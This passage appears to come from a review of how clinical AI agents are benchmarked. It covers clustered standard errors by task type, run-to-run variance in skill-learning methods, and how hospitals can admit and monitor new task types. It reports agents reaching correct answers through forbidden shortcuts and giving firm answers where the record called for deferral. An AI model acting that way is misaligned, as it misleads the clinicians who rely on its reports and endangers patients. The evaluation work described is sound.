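Adding patients to each type increases n but not k, so it shrinks only the second term. In the six-type example, even unlimited patients would lower the standard error only from 15.1 to 14.4 points.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks help even less. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between an agent's consistency on a given task, which more attempts help measure, and the variation in its results between tasks, which more tasks help measure, but neither adds a task type to the evaluation.

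### Whether a correlation of 0.5 is realistic

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption, because neither GRASP nor MedicalRSI publishes enough scores for individual task types to estimate it. MedicalRSI's trained solver without skills scored 7 out of 10 on the potassium check, 6 out of 10 on average glucose, and 13 out of 40 on the other four types combined. Depending on how those 13 successes were spread across the four types, the estimate of ρ could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.55.

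Other tests give a rough idea of ρ. *ART* has 200 tasks in each of three categories, which are broader than MedAgentBench's task types. GPT-4o mini solved 100% of the tasks that retrieve a value, 28% of those that aggregate values over 24 hours, and 32% of those that apply a threshold, which implies a ρ of about 0.54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 100%, 64% and 38%, which implies a ρ of about 0.38. Both estimates come from only three categories and from old models.

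Miller reports clustered standard errors for three popular tests that are 1.1 to 3.05 times the naive ones. One test, MGSM, asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, which is surprisingly low for translations of the same question. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents outside medicine, even repeated attempts at the same scenario had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion. When an agent's repeated attempts at one task correlate this weakly, its results on different tasks of the same type can't correlate strongly either.

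A ρ of 0.5 may therefore be somewhat high for a typical agent, but it is probably too low for GPT-5.5, which solves every task in some MedAgentBench types and none in others. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. With six types of ten tasks each, the standard error is 12 points at ρ = 0.3, nearly twice the naive figure, and 9 points at ρ = 0.1.

### Six held-out types, then fifteen others

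Wang and colleagues tested on two sets of unseen task types, so comparing the two shows directly how much results depend on which types are chosen. All the methods in the table use Qwen3.5-9B to do the tasks, and none trained on any of these types. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | Six types (60 tasks) | Fifteen types (450 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.0 | 38.4 |
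| Untrained model with its own skills | 18.3 | 42.0 |
| STaR | 30.0 | 54.4 |
| Reflexion | 31.7 | 48.2 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 51.6 |
| Untrained model with skills from GPT-6.1-Sol | 43.1 | 59.7 |
| Untrained model with skills from a fine-tuned 9B writer | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| The same, after the writer's GRPO training | 52.7 | 59.8 |
| MedicalRSI | 66.1 | 74.1 |

Every method scores 4 to 24 points higher on the fifteen task types than on the six, and five of the 36 pairs of methods change order. GRPO leads STaR by 8.3 points on the six types but trails it by 2.8 on the fifteen. Their order still changes after subtracting the untrained model's score, because GRPO's transferred gain falls from 18.3 points to 13.2 while STaR's rises from 10.0 to 16.0.

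These experiments do not establish whether GRPO or STaR transfers better to unseen clinical task types, because neither method's lead is large compared with its uncertainty. On the six types, the GRPO-trained model solved 23 tasks and the STaR-trained model solved 18. Each score has a standard error of at least 6 points, even without counting the uncertainty from which types were chosen. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, STaR led by 10 points on the same six types.

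The choice of task types also affects which skill writer scores higher. Skills from the fine-tuned 9B writer score 5.9 points higher than those from GPT-6.1-Sol on the six types, but 6.5 points lower on the fifteen. After GRPO training, the 9B writer leads by 9.6 points on the six types and by only 0.1 on the fifteen. If the results on the fifteen types are typical, a hospital with access to a strong general model would have much less reason to train its own skill writer.

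MedicalRSI's lead looks more reliable. It beats the next best method by 13.4 points on the six task types and by 14.2 on the fifteen.

The paper's standard errors understate how large such changes could be. Wang and colleagues calculate them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing test tasks at random from their set, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. This treats each task as independent. It shows how the score might change with other patients on the same six task types, but gives little information about how it might change with six other types.

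For the untrained model, the bootstrap standard errors are 5.0 points on the six types and 2.4 on the fifteen. By these figures, the 18.4-point rise from the six to the fifteen is more than three times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance. With ρ = 0.5, the standard errors grow to about 12 and 9 points, and the rise is only 1.2 times its standard error, so ordinary variation in which types were drawn could explain it. The team also wrote the fifteen types instead of drawing them from the same pool as the six, so the fifteen may be easier.

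Rankings of the newest agents also depend on which tasks are chosen. Liu and colleagues found that no agent was best in every category of HealthAgentBench. Claude Opus 5.5 solved five more tasks on the benchmark than GPT-6 Astra. But if a team had tested only two of the nine categories, GPT-6 Astra would have solved more tasks in 9 of the 36 possible pairs of categories, and the two agents would have tied in another 7.

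### Why GRASP's runs differ so much

GRASP's held-out scores also vary widely between training runs that use the same task types. On version 1 of MedAgentBench, four of the five models have held-out scores with standard deviations between 14.5 and 20.9 points when they use GRASP's skills. When one model used skills that another had written, the standard deviation reached 37.5 points. Without skills, the same models have standard deviations of only 0.6 to 3.5 points, so most of the variation comes from what the agent learned in each run.

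Moll and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, but ran the skill writer at 0.7 so that its proposals would differ. One run may therefore produce a rule that another does not. With only two held-out types, a rule that completely fixes one, such as a rule giving the correct code for blood glucose, raises the score by 50 points.

The paper does not report scores for each held-out type, but we can partly test this explanation using its averages. Each run solves a whole number of the 60 tasks, so only a few sets of three results match the published mean and standard deviation. The table lists all of them.

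| Model and method | Mean ± standard deviation | Tasks solved out of 60 in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, a note after each failure | 15.6 ± 25.5 | 27, 1, 0 |
| GPT-4.1, GRASP | 27.2 ± 16.9 | 28, 11, 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GRASP | 41.7 ± 20.9 | 38, 24, 13 or 37, 26, 12 |
| GPT-5.4, GRASP | 80.6 ± 6.7 | 53, 46, 46 or 52, 49, 44 |
| GPT-5.4, with skills that Gemini wrote | 58.9 ± 37.5 | 60, 30, 16 or 58, 35, 13 or 53, 43, 10 |

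GPT-5.4's scores, in the first row, look like the result of a single rule that determines whether the agent solves a whole task type. In one run it solved almost 30 tasks, the number in one type, and in the other two it solved almost none. GPT-4.1 also solved close to 30 in its best run, but its other runs were well above zero. Gemini's scores are spread more evenly, which suggests that its skills fixed some tasks of a type and not others. A single rule that affects a whole type therefore explains only part of the variation.

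Even the first row is not conclusive, because the 27 solved tasks could come from both types. Only the scores for each type would show whether they do. Moll and colleagues have released the accuracy of every run with their code, so readers can check the reconstructed totals against it.

GPT-4.1 averaged 27.2% on the held-out tasks, but no run scored near that value. One run solved 47% of the tasks, and the other two solved 17% and 18%. A hospital that trained the agent once would therefore probably have got a worse agent than the average implies, with a one-in-three chance of a much better one.

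GPT-5.4 wrote useful skills much more reliably. When gpt-oss-120b used the libraries from GPT-5.4's three runs, its held-out score averaged 77.8% with a standard deviation of 1.0, and it solved 46 or 47 tasks with each library. All three libraries seem to have included what the held-out types required.

A low temperature setting may add to the all-or-nothing pattern. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because a question that a model gets right 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time can become one it always gets wrong. In his true-or-false example, this triples the smallest variance that repeated attempts can achieve. Tasks of one clinical type are so alike that this rounding could affect many of them in the same direction.

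On version 2, the held-out scores with GRASP's skills vary much less, by 1.0 to 4.7 points for every model except DeepSeek V4 Flash (22.5 points). Nearly all of the patients in version 2 probably need no order, which would leave few orders for a new rule to trigger.

### How many training runs are enough

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a measure that helps to decide how often to repeat an experiment:

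ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between systems, and the rest is noise between runs of the same system. The published means and standard deviations give an ICC of about 0.57 for the five models with GRASP's skills on the held-out types of version 1. The reliability of an average over r runs is r × ICC / (1 + (r − 1) × ICC), which is 0.80 for three runs and 0.87 for five.

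Three to five runs are therefore enough to separate the models reasonably well on these two task types. But every run used the same two types, so the results give no evidence of how the models would rank on two others. The same limit applies to the confidence intervals that Moll and colleagues calculate by resampling their runs. With gpt-oss-120b, GRASP leads the next best method on the held-out types by 25.0 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 44.0. That interval would be wider if it allowed for a different choice of types.

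MedicalRSI's scores vary less from run to run. Three training runs with Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.1%, 63.2% and 70.8% on the held-out types, a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The headline figure is the median, 66.1%, so Wang and colleagues did not select their best run.

These scores vary less than GRASP's because of how the test is set up. It has six task types, so fixing a whole type raises the score by 17 points instead of 50. The score also averages over 16 skills for each new type, which hides the variation between individual skills. All three runs started from the same initial fine-tuning on skills, so their scores don't show the variation from that stage. A hospital that deploys one skill from one training run should expect more variation than 3.8 points.

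Wang and colleagues report repeated runs only for MedicalRSI. If GRPO and STaR scores vary as much from run to run, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of more than 5 points. The uncertainty about tasks and task types would add to this.

### What a sound report contains

Most of the remedies take little effort, and the first requires no new tests. A team that has tested an agent on six held-out task types can report the score for each type. Readers can then see whether an overall score of 50% means that the agent solved half the tasks of every type or all the tasks of three types and none of the others, and they can estimate ρ themselves. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, for example "60 tasks of 6 types" instead of "60 tasks".

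Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole types. For six types of ten tasks, the procedure is:

1. Draw six types at random from the six, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all ten tasks of each drawn type and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling task types is unreliable when there are very few of them. GRASP's two held-out types allow only three different resamples (the first type twice, the second type twice, or one of each), so no calculation can produce a trustworthy interval from them.

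Comparisons between methods should be paired, meaning that the team subtracts the two methods' results on each task before averaging. A hard task then lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. If the two methods' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

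Wang and colleagues pair their results by task. On the six held-out types, MedicalRSI's lead over the next best method has a standard error of about 3 points with pairing, compared with about 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that both methods share, but not the variation from task types that suit one method better than the other.

A significance test can also pair results by type. If two methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to come out ahead on any given type. The chance that the same method wins on all six types would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so a test by type could not give a p-value below about 0.03. With the two types in GRASP's held-out split, the chance is 50%, so such a test could never show that GRASP beats a rival there, however large its lead. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001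 for every comparison, but their test treats the tasks as independent.

The table shows which of these practices the two main studies follow for their held-out types on MedAgentBench.

| Practice | GRASP | MedicalRSI |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each held-out type | No | Two of six types, with one skill each |
| Intervals that resample types | No, they resample training runs | No, they resample tasks |
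| Repeated training | Three or five runs of each method | Three runs of MedicalRSI with one model |
| Paired comparisons | No | Yes, by task |
| More than one set of held-out types | One pair in each benchmark version | Six types, then fifteen new ones |

Rotating the held-out types would reduce the uncertainty most. MedicalRSI's benchmark has 32 types, so a team could divide them into five groups and train five times, leaving out a different group each time, to get a held-out score for every type. With ρ = 0.5 and 50% accuracy, the standard error would fall from 15 points to between 6 and 7. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the five training sets overlap, so the scores are not fully independent. Each group would test a different agent, so the combined result would describe the training method rather than any one agent.

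For GRASP, Moll and colleagues train the open models five times, holding out the same two task types each time. Rotating the held-out pair across the five runs would cover all ten types without any extra training runs. The team could no longer tell whether a high score came from a lucky run or an easy pair of types, but it would have evidence about ten types instead of two.

Software for these statistics already exists. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates clustered and paired intervals from a table with one row per test item, and according to its paper, every routine in it is decades old. Teams mainly lack enough task types. A test with ten patients per type needs 55 types to get the standard error down to 5 points at 50% accuracy and ρ = 0.5. With unlimited patients it would still need 50, more than the 47 that Wang and colleagues have across both of their sets.

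## Using agents where clinical tasks change over time

No published test covers enough task types to predict reliably how an agent will handle the next protocol a hospital adopts. A hospital whose work keeps changing therefore has to keep testing its agent and needs to know which changes require a new test.

### How clinical work changes

Some changes only replace a number. In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. Other changes replace codes. When US hospitals adopted a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases in October 2015, the code for uncomplicated type 2 diabetes changed from 250.00 to E11.9. The MIMIC-IV records contain codes from both editions, so an agent that searches for one code misses the patients filed under the other.

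New drugs change which treatment is correct. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents audited past hospital care and language models graded the audits. One of the criteria the graders disagreed on most was about heart failure, where the correct treatment depends on when the patient was in hospital.

Software updates add new kinds of data to clinical work. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists newly announced functions of the Epic record system that bring genetic results and device readings into clinicians' work. An agent may not have been trained on such data, and Frew and colleagues' fine-tuned models lost accuracy on resource types left out of their training. Sometimes the whole task is new. Version 2 of MedAgentBench includes ordering a COVID booster, a task that did not exist before 2021.

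The patients can also change while the task stays the same. Epic's sepsis model is a prediction tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Xu and colleagues report that its alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case.

A change creates a new task type only if it changes the steps the agent has to follow. The table shows how this rule applies to invented changes at a hospital that already uses an agent for magnesium orders.

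| Change | Kind of change | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace magnesium below 1.7 instead of 1.8 | Changed rule | The new number |
| Accept results up to 96 hours old instead of 24 | Changed rule | The new time window |
| Use a product with a different code | Changed rule | The new code |
| Check kidney function first and halve the dose if it is poor | Borderline | One more lookup and one more decision |
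| Stop drugs that prolong the QTc interval | New type | Different searches, a different rule and a different kind of order |

A familiar ordering task that gains a lookup step is a borderline case, best treated as a new task type. An agent that has practised the old version may skip the lookup and still place an order that looks normal.

### Old rules that persist

When a clinical rule changes, the old rule can remain in several parts of an agent. Staff can replace it in the prompt, but if a learned skill repeats it, they have to find and edit that skill too. GRASP makes this fairly easy because Moll and colleagues store each skill as a text file with its history, including the failure that prompted it and any earlier skill it replaced. Staff can search the files for an old threshold, such as "1.8", or an old drug code. They can't search a model's weights this way, and a model trained on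 hundreds of orders at the old threshold may keep using it after the prompt changes. Neither GRASP nor MedicalRSI tests a rule change, since their rules stay the same throughout.

A hospital can test whether an agent follows a changed rule by using patients for whom the old and new rules require different actions. If the threshold for ordering magnesium drops from 1.8 to 1.7, an agent that follows the new rule orders nothing for a patient at 1.75, while one that still follows the old rule orders a dose. A patient at 1.4 gets a dose under both rules, so that case doesn't show which rule the agent used. Few patients fall between the two thresholds, so a random sample could easily miss them.

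Giving an agent a policy document may not be enough to make it follow the policy. In CliniCARE-Bench, agents can search a collection of clinical guidelines and quality rules. When Chatrath and colleagues removed the collection for five systems on 148 cases, accuracy changed by −4.7 to +2.7 points, and no change was distinguishable from chance. This may be because the models already knew these published standards, or because some questions state much of the rule. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect an agent to follow a local document that contradicts what it learned in training. Even with access to the documents, the 16 systems in the main test cited on average only 41% to 70% of those that governed a case.

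It may be safer to have a separate tool apply the rule than to rely on the model. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which agents performed clinical calculations. With calculators built for each task, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. A hospital could put the magnesium table into such a tool, and its pharmacists would then update one table when the dose changed. The agent would still have to find the right result and call the tool, and the experiment did not test changing rules.

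### What a changing task mix does to the average

When new types arrive, overall accuracy depends on how much of the work they make up. If s is their share of all tasks, then

overall accuracy = (1 − s) × familiar accuracy + s × held-out accuracy = familiar accuracy − s × raw gap

Take GPT-4.1 (84.9% on familiar types and 27.2% on held-out ones with GRASP's skills) and GPT-5.4 (85.4% and 80.6%). Suppose a fifth of a hospital's work becomes new types, and the held-out scores hold for them. For every 1,000 tasks:

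| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures when all tasks are familiar | 151 | 146 |
| Failures in 800 familiar tasks | 121 | 117 |
| Failures in 200 new tasks | 146 | 39 |
| Overall accuracy after the change | 73.4% | 84.4% |

GPT-4.1 performs as well as before on four-fifths of the work but fails nearly three-quarters of the rest, which accounts for more than half of all its failures. Patients who need the new protocol therefore bear most of the harm. The overall accuracy of 73% does not show how unevenly the failures are distributed.

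The held-out scores probably come from two glucose queries, and GPT-4.1's score varied widely between training runs. If its held-out score were one standard deviation below or above its average, its overall accuracy would be 70% or 77%, respectively. The calculation therefore illustrates how averages behave and does not forecast any particular hospital's results.

New task types usually make up a small share of the work at first, which makes an agent's lower accuracy on them harder to notice. If they make up 5% of the work, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy falls by only 2.9 points. A hospital would need to grade about 600 randomly chosen tasks before a drop of that size exceeded two standard errors. Grading ten tasks of the new type would reveal the problem much sooner. An agent that solves 85% of a type has only a 1% chance of solving five or fewer out of ten, while an agent that solves 27% has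 a 97% chance.

Adapting to new task types raises an agent's overall accuracy only slightly when most of its tasks are familiar. MedicalRSI solves 89.5% of tasks of familiar types. On new types, its accuracy rises from 43.3% at first encounter to 66.1% after it has written skills for them. If a fifth of the tasks are of new types, overall accuracy rises from 80.3% to 84.8%, although failures on the new types fall by two-fifths.

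### Correct answers that rest on defective work

A per-type score can still mislead if it covers only the final answer. CliniCARE-Bench measures how often agents reach a correct answer in an unacceptable way. It contains 25 audit questions, each with 30 patients from MIMIC-IV. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

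For each question, clinicians also wrote a list of required steps and forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. A language model checks the agent's report and its log of requests against the list. Defect-free accuracy counts an answer only if it is correct and the agent took no forbidden shortcut. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the 16 systems. The last column covers only cases in which one of the two indeterminate answers was correct.

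| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Wrongly answered yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 56.1 | 52.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 3.4 points behind GPT-5.5 on accuracy, but 13.4 points behind when the scoring penalizes shortcuts. About one in five of its correct answers involved a forbidden shortcut. But it was the least likely of all 16 systems to give a firm answer that the record could not support, so shortcut use and unsupported answers need to be measured separately.

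One case concerns a patient with liver disease who arrived confused and had fluid in the abdomen. The agents had to decide whether the record established what had triggered the confusion. Infection of the fluid is a dangerous possible trigger, but nobody had sampled it, so the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of them ruled out the infection without a test result. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered no. Grading only the answer would rank the three systems that answered correctly first, even though they completed none of the five required steps and one of them stated 95% confidence.

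An agent can also retrieve the right records and misinterpret them, an error that checking its searches alone would not catch. In a PhysicianBench run that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because of a problem in her pituitary gland. It then concluded from one raised hormone level that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased, and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that she did not need and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

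The scores in CliniCARE-Bench are themselves uncertain. Three AI systems set the reference answers by majority vote, using detailed criteria that the tested agents did not see. Two of those systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also took the test, which may have raised their accuracy. The reference answers matched a clinician's in 64 of 70 sampled cases, but in only 18 of the 24 where the three systems had disagreed. The clinicians also read the systems' reports before answering. A shorter article about the benchmark, by Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, calls their judgment independent, but the full paper acknowledges that it was not truly independent. The process grades are uncertain too, since a panel of five AI judges disagreed about 16% of the criteria. These weaknesses make small differences between systems unreliable, but are unlikely to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro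 lost three times as many points as GPT-5.5.

The results by question support testing each task type separately. When Chatrath and colleagues compared every pair of systems on every question, the system with the lower overall accuracy scored higher in 30.2% of these comparisons. With only 30 patients per question, some of these reversals are due to chance. But chance can't explain the widest spread, on the question about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, where accuracy ranged from 23% to 90% across systems.

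### Admitting a new task type

A hospital can require permission for each new type of task an agent takes on. The table sets out a possible procedure. No study has tested the whole procedure, and only some of its steps have experimental support.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the type on local records | Evidence | Accuracy varies widely between task types, even for one system |
| Score patients who need action separately | Evidence | An agent that does nothing can pass many tasks |
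| Retest the types already in use | Evidence | Changes that fix some tasks can break others |
| Have a clinician approve every order at first | Proposal | Expert recommendations |
| Monitor each type in live use | Proposal | Expert recommendations and the sepsis alerts |
| Hand unfamiliar requests to staff | Proposal | Indirect evidence that agents answer when they should defer |

For the first test, the hospital needs past patients and a correct outcome for each. It should balance the types of cases it selects, as Chatrath and colleagues did by balancing each question between likely yes, no and indeterminate cases. For an order protocol, these would be patients who need an order, patients who don't, and patients whose records don't contain enough information to decide. In MedAgentBench's thyroid protocol, only one of 30 patients needed action. At that rate, a hospital would have to search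 about 900 records to find 30 patients who did. If the agent then handled all 30 correctly, the hospital could be 95% confident that the agent's accuracy on such patients was at least 90%.

Two clinicians should agree on the correct outcomes before the test. Two reviewers who judged the same CliniCARE-Bench cases agreed on only 80% of them, though a protocol with explicit thresholds should cause less disagreement. Clinicians labelled each rule in that benchmark by its origin, such as a published guideline or a choice made for the benchmark. A hospital that labels its own rules this way will know which tests to rewrite when a guideline changes.

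The tests for existing task types are worth keeping, because a new skill can make an agent worse at tasks it already handles. When Moll and colleagues removed GRASP's limit on broken tasks, accuracy on familiar types fell from 88.8% to 81.8%. When they counted only fixes and ignored broken tasks, it fell to 80.2% and varied much more between runs. These comparisons rest on few runs, but they point in the same direction.

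The hospital should also repeat the tests after any change to the model or the record system. Moll and colleagues warn that companies may change the models they offer online without notice, so the hospital should run some tests on a regular schedule too.

Supervised use comes next. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, a proposal for specialist nurses to help check AI output, would require an authorised clinician to review medication changes and executable orders. This protects patients from wrong orders if the reviewer has time to check the reasoning, as the adrenal case requires. It doesn't catch orders the agent failed to place, so the hospital also needs someone to review a sample of patients for whom the agent ordered nothing.

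Running the agent several times and looking for disagreement is a poor substitute for review. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases, and each system gave the same wrong answer all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high only increased its score from 71.6% to 72.3%.

After a task type passes supervised use, the hospital can grade a random sample of its tasks each month. It can also track how often the agent places an order, which takes no grading. A sudden rise, like the one in sepsis alerts, may mean that the patients or the agent have changed, and staff can then investigate.

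Monitoring by task type requires software that classifies each request. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of a record-search system in live use, provides a labelling scheme that is a starting point. The scheme separates a request to summarise a patient's epilepsy history from a request to draft a note about a recent admission. It also records how much of the chart the request covers and whether someone should review it. A hospital that uses agents for orders would need finer labels, for example to tell potassium replacement from magnesium replacement.

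The same labels let the software apply the handover rule by comparing each request with the list of admitted types and sending everything else to staff. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* similarly says that an agent should not go beyond its defined scope without explicit clinical approval. The decision to hand over should not depend on the agent's judgment alone. All 16 systems in CliniCARE-Bench gave firm answers in at least a fifth of the cases that called for deferral. This supports the rule only indirectly, because those cases involved unclear evidence rather than unfamiliar procedures.

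The trade-off in handing new tasks to staff depends on the agent. In the earlier example with 200 new tasks, handing them all to staff would prevent 146 failures by GPT-4.1, but staff would also take on 54 tasks that it would have done correctly. With GPT-5.4, handing them over would prevent only 39 failures, and staff would take on 161 tasks it would have done correctly. The hospital can't know how often its agent will fail on a new type of task until it has tested it, so there is good reason to hand the work to staff first and test the agent quickly.

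### Whether a new type needs new approval

The rules for medical software depend mainly on a product's intended use, so they do not correspond exactly to task types. US law excludes some software from medical device regulation, including administrative software and certain tools whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. An agent that looks up appointments may be excluded, but one that orders potassium without review is much less likely to be.

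The maker of a regulated device usually needs agreement from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker obtain that agreement in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their risks. In its guidance, the FDA expects the changes to be specific and to keep the device within its intended use.

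A planned update to a dosing table could fit into such a plan, but open-ended permission to add any future protocol probably could not, because the maker can't describe or design tests for protocols that don't exist yet. A new task type that closely resembles an existing one, such as phosphate replacement after magnesium, is a less clear case. It would depend largely on whether the maker had described the agent's purpose as "electrolyte replacement" or "magnesium replacement".

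The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar test for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A hospital that makes such a change itself can take on the legal duties of a provider, which could happen if its staff write new skills for an agent it bought. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and organisations that use the systems to monitor how they operate and keep logs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

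*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* notes that a 2025 FDA draft guidance on AI in medical devices also covers risk management and monitoring over a product's whole life. These duties support the retesting and monitoring steps above, but they do not set a minimum accuracy for agents on new task types. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* says that standards for adaptive systems are still developing and that liability is unclear when an agent contributes to a clinical decision. Before adding a task type, a hospital should therefore agree with the vendor on who is responsible for testing it and whether it changes the product's intended use.

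### Live use and the debate about readiness

There is much less evidence from live use than from benchmarks. Xu and colleagues mapped 29 medical agents and graded the evidence for each from E0 to E3. Twenty are at E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) and nine are at E1 (an early evaluation without effects on patients). None has reached E2 (a prospective study of clinical impact) or E3 (a randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients). The map therefore contains no prospective results for different task types.

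Companies publish figures about single tasks. Cohere Health reports that its agent processes more than 12 million requests for insurers to approve treatment each year and approves 90% of submissions automatically. These figures measure how much work the agent does, but a hospital or insurer would also need to know how many of the approvals were right.

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Kameron Black, a physician who worked on MedAgentBench, expects agents to be ready for basic clinical "housekeeping" sooner than people had thought. He considers real-world pilots feasible with careful design and consent. Later benchmark results support him on the tasks he had in mind, as the best score on MedAgentBench's original 300 tasks has risen from about 70% to 94%. He also wants to know first how often agents make errors and what kinds they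 make.

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article in PLOS Medicine, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should cover the whole course of an agent's work. They would check whether each action is appropriate when the agent takes it, whether the agent avoids unsafe steps, and whether it wastes medical tests or money. They recommend that expert panels define a range of acceptable practice, since good doctors can handle the same patient differently, and update that range as medicine changes. They expect agents to support clinicians for the foreseeable future and want stricter evaluations for any that work on their own.

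Ardic's (2026) mini review in Frontiers in Digital Health finds that most evidence on clinical agents comes from technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. This matters because, as *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* explains, a test on fixed cases can show that a model's output is plausible, but showing whether patients do better once clinicians act on it requires a comparison with usual care.

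The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Jonathan Chen, the senior author of MedAgentBench, also helped lead a report on the state of clinical AI. According to Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026), many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow or controlled tests that leave out the uncertainty of everyday care. Black argues for pilots of routine tasks, which would also let hospitals collect the prospective evidence that the critics want.

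The main disagreement is over how much an agent should be allowed to do on the basis of a good benchmark score. For a familiar lookup that a clinician can check in seconds, a high score and a local test seem enough to start a supervised pilot. For an order under a protocol the agent has never practised, a high score on other task types is weak evidence, and the hospital should test the agent on past records before it drafts anything for a current patient.
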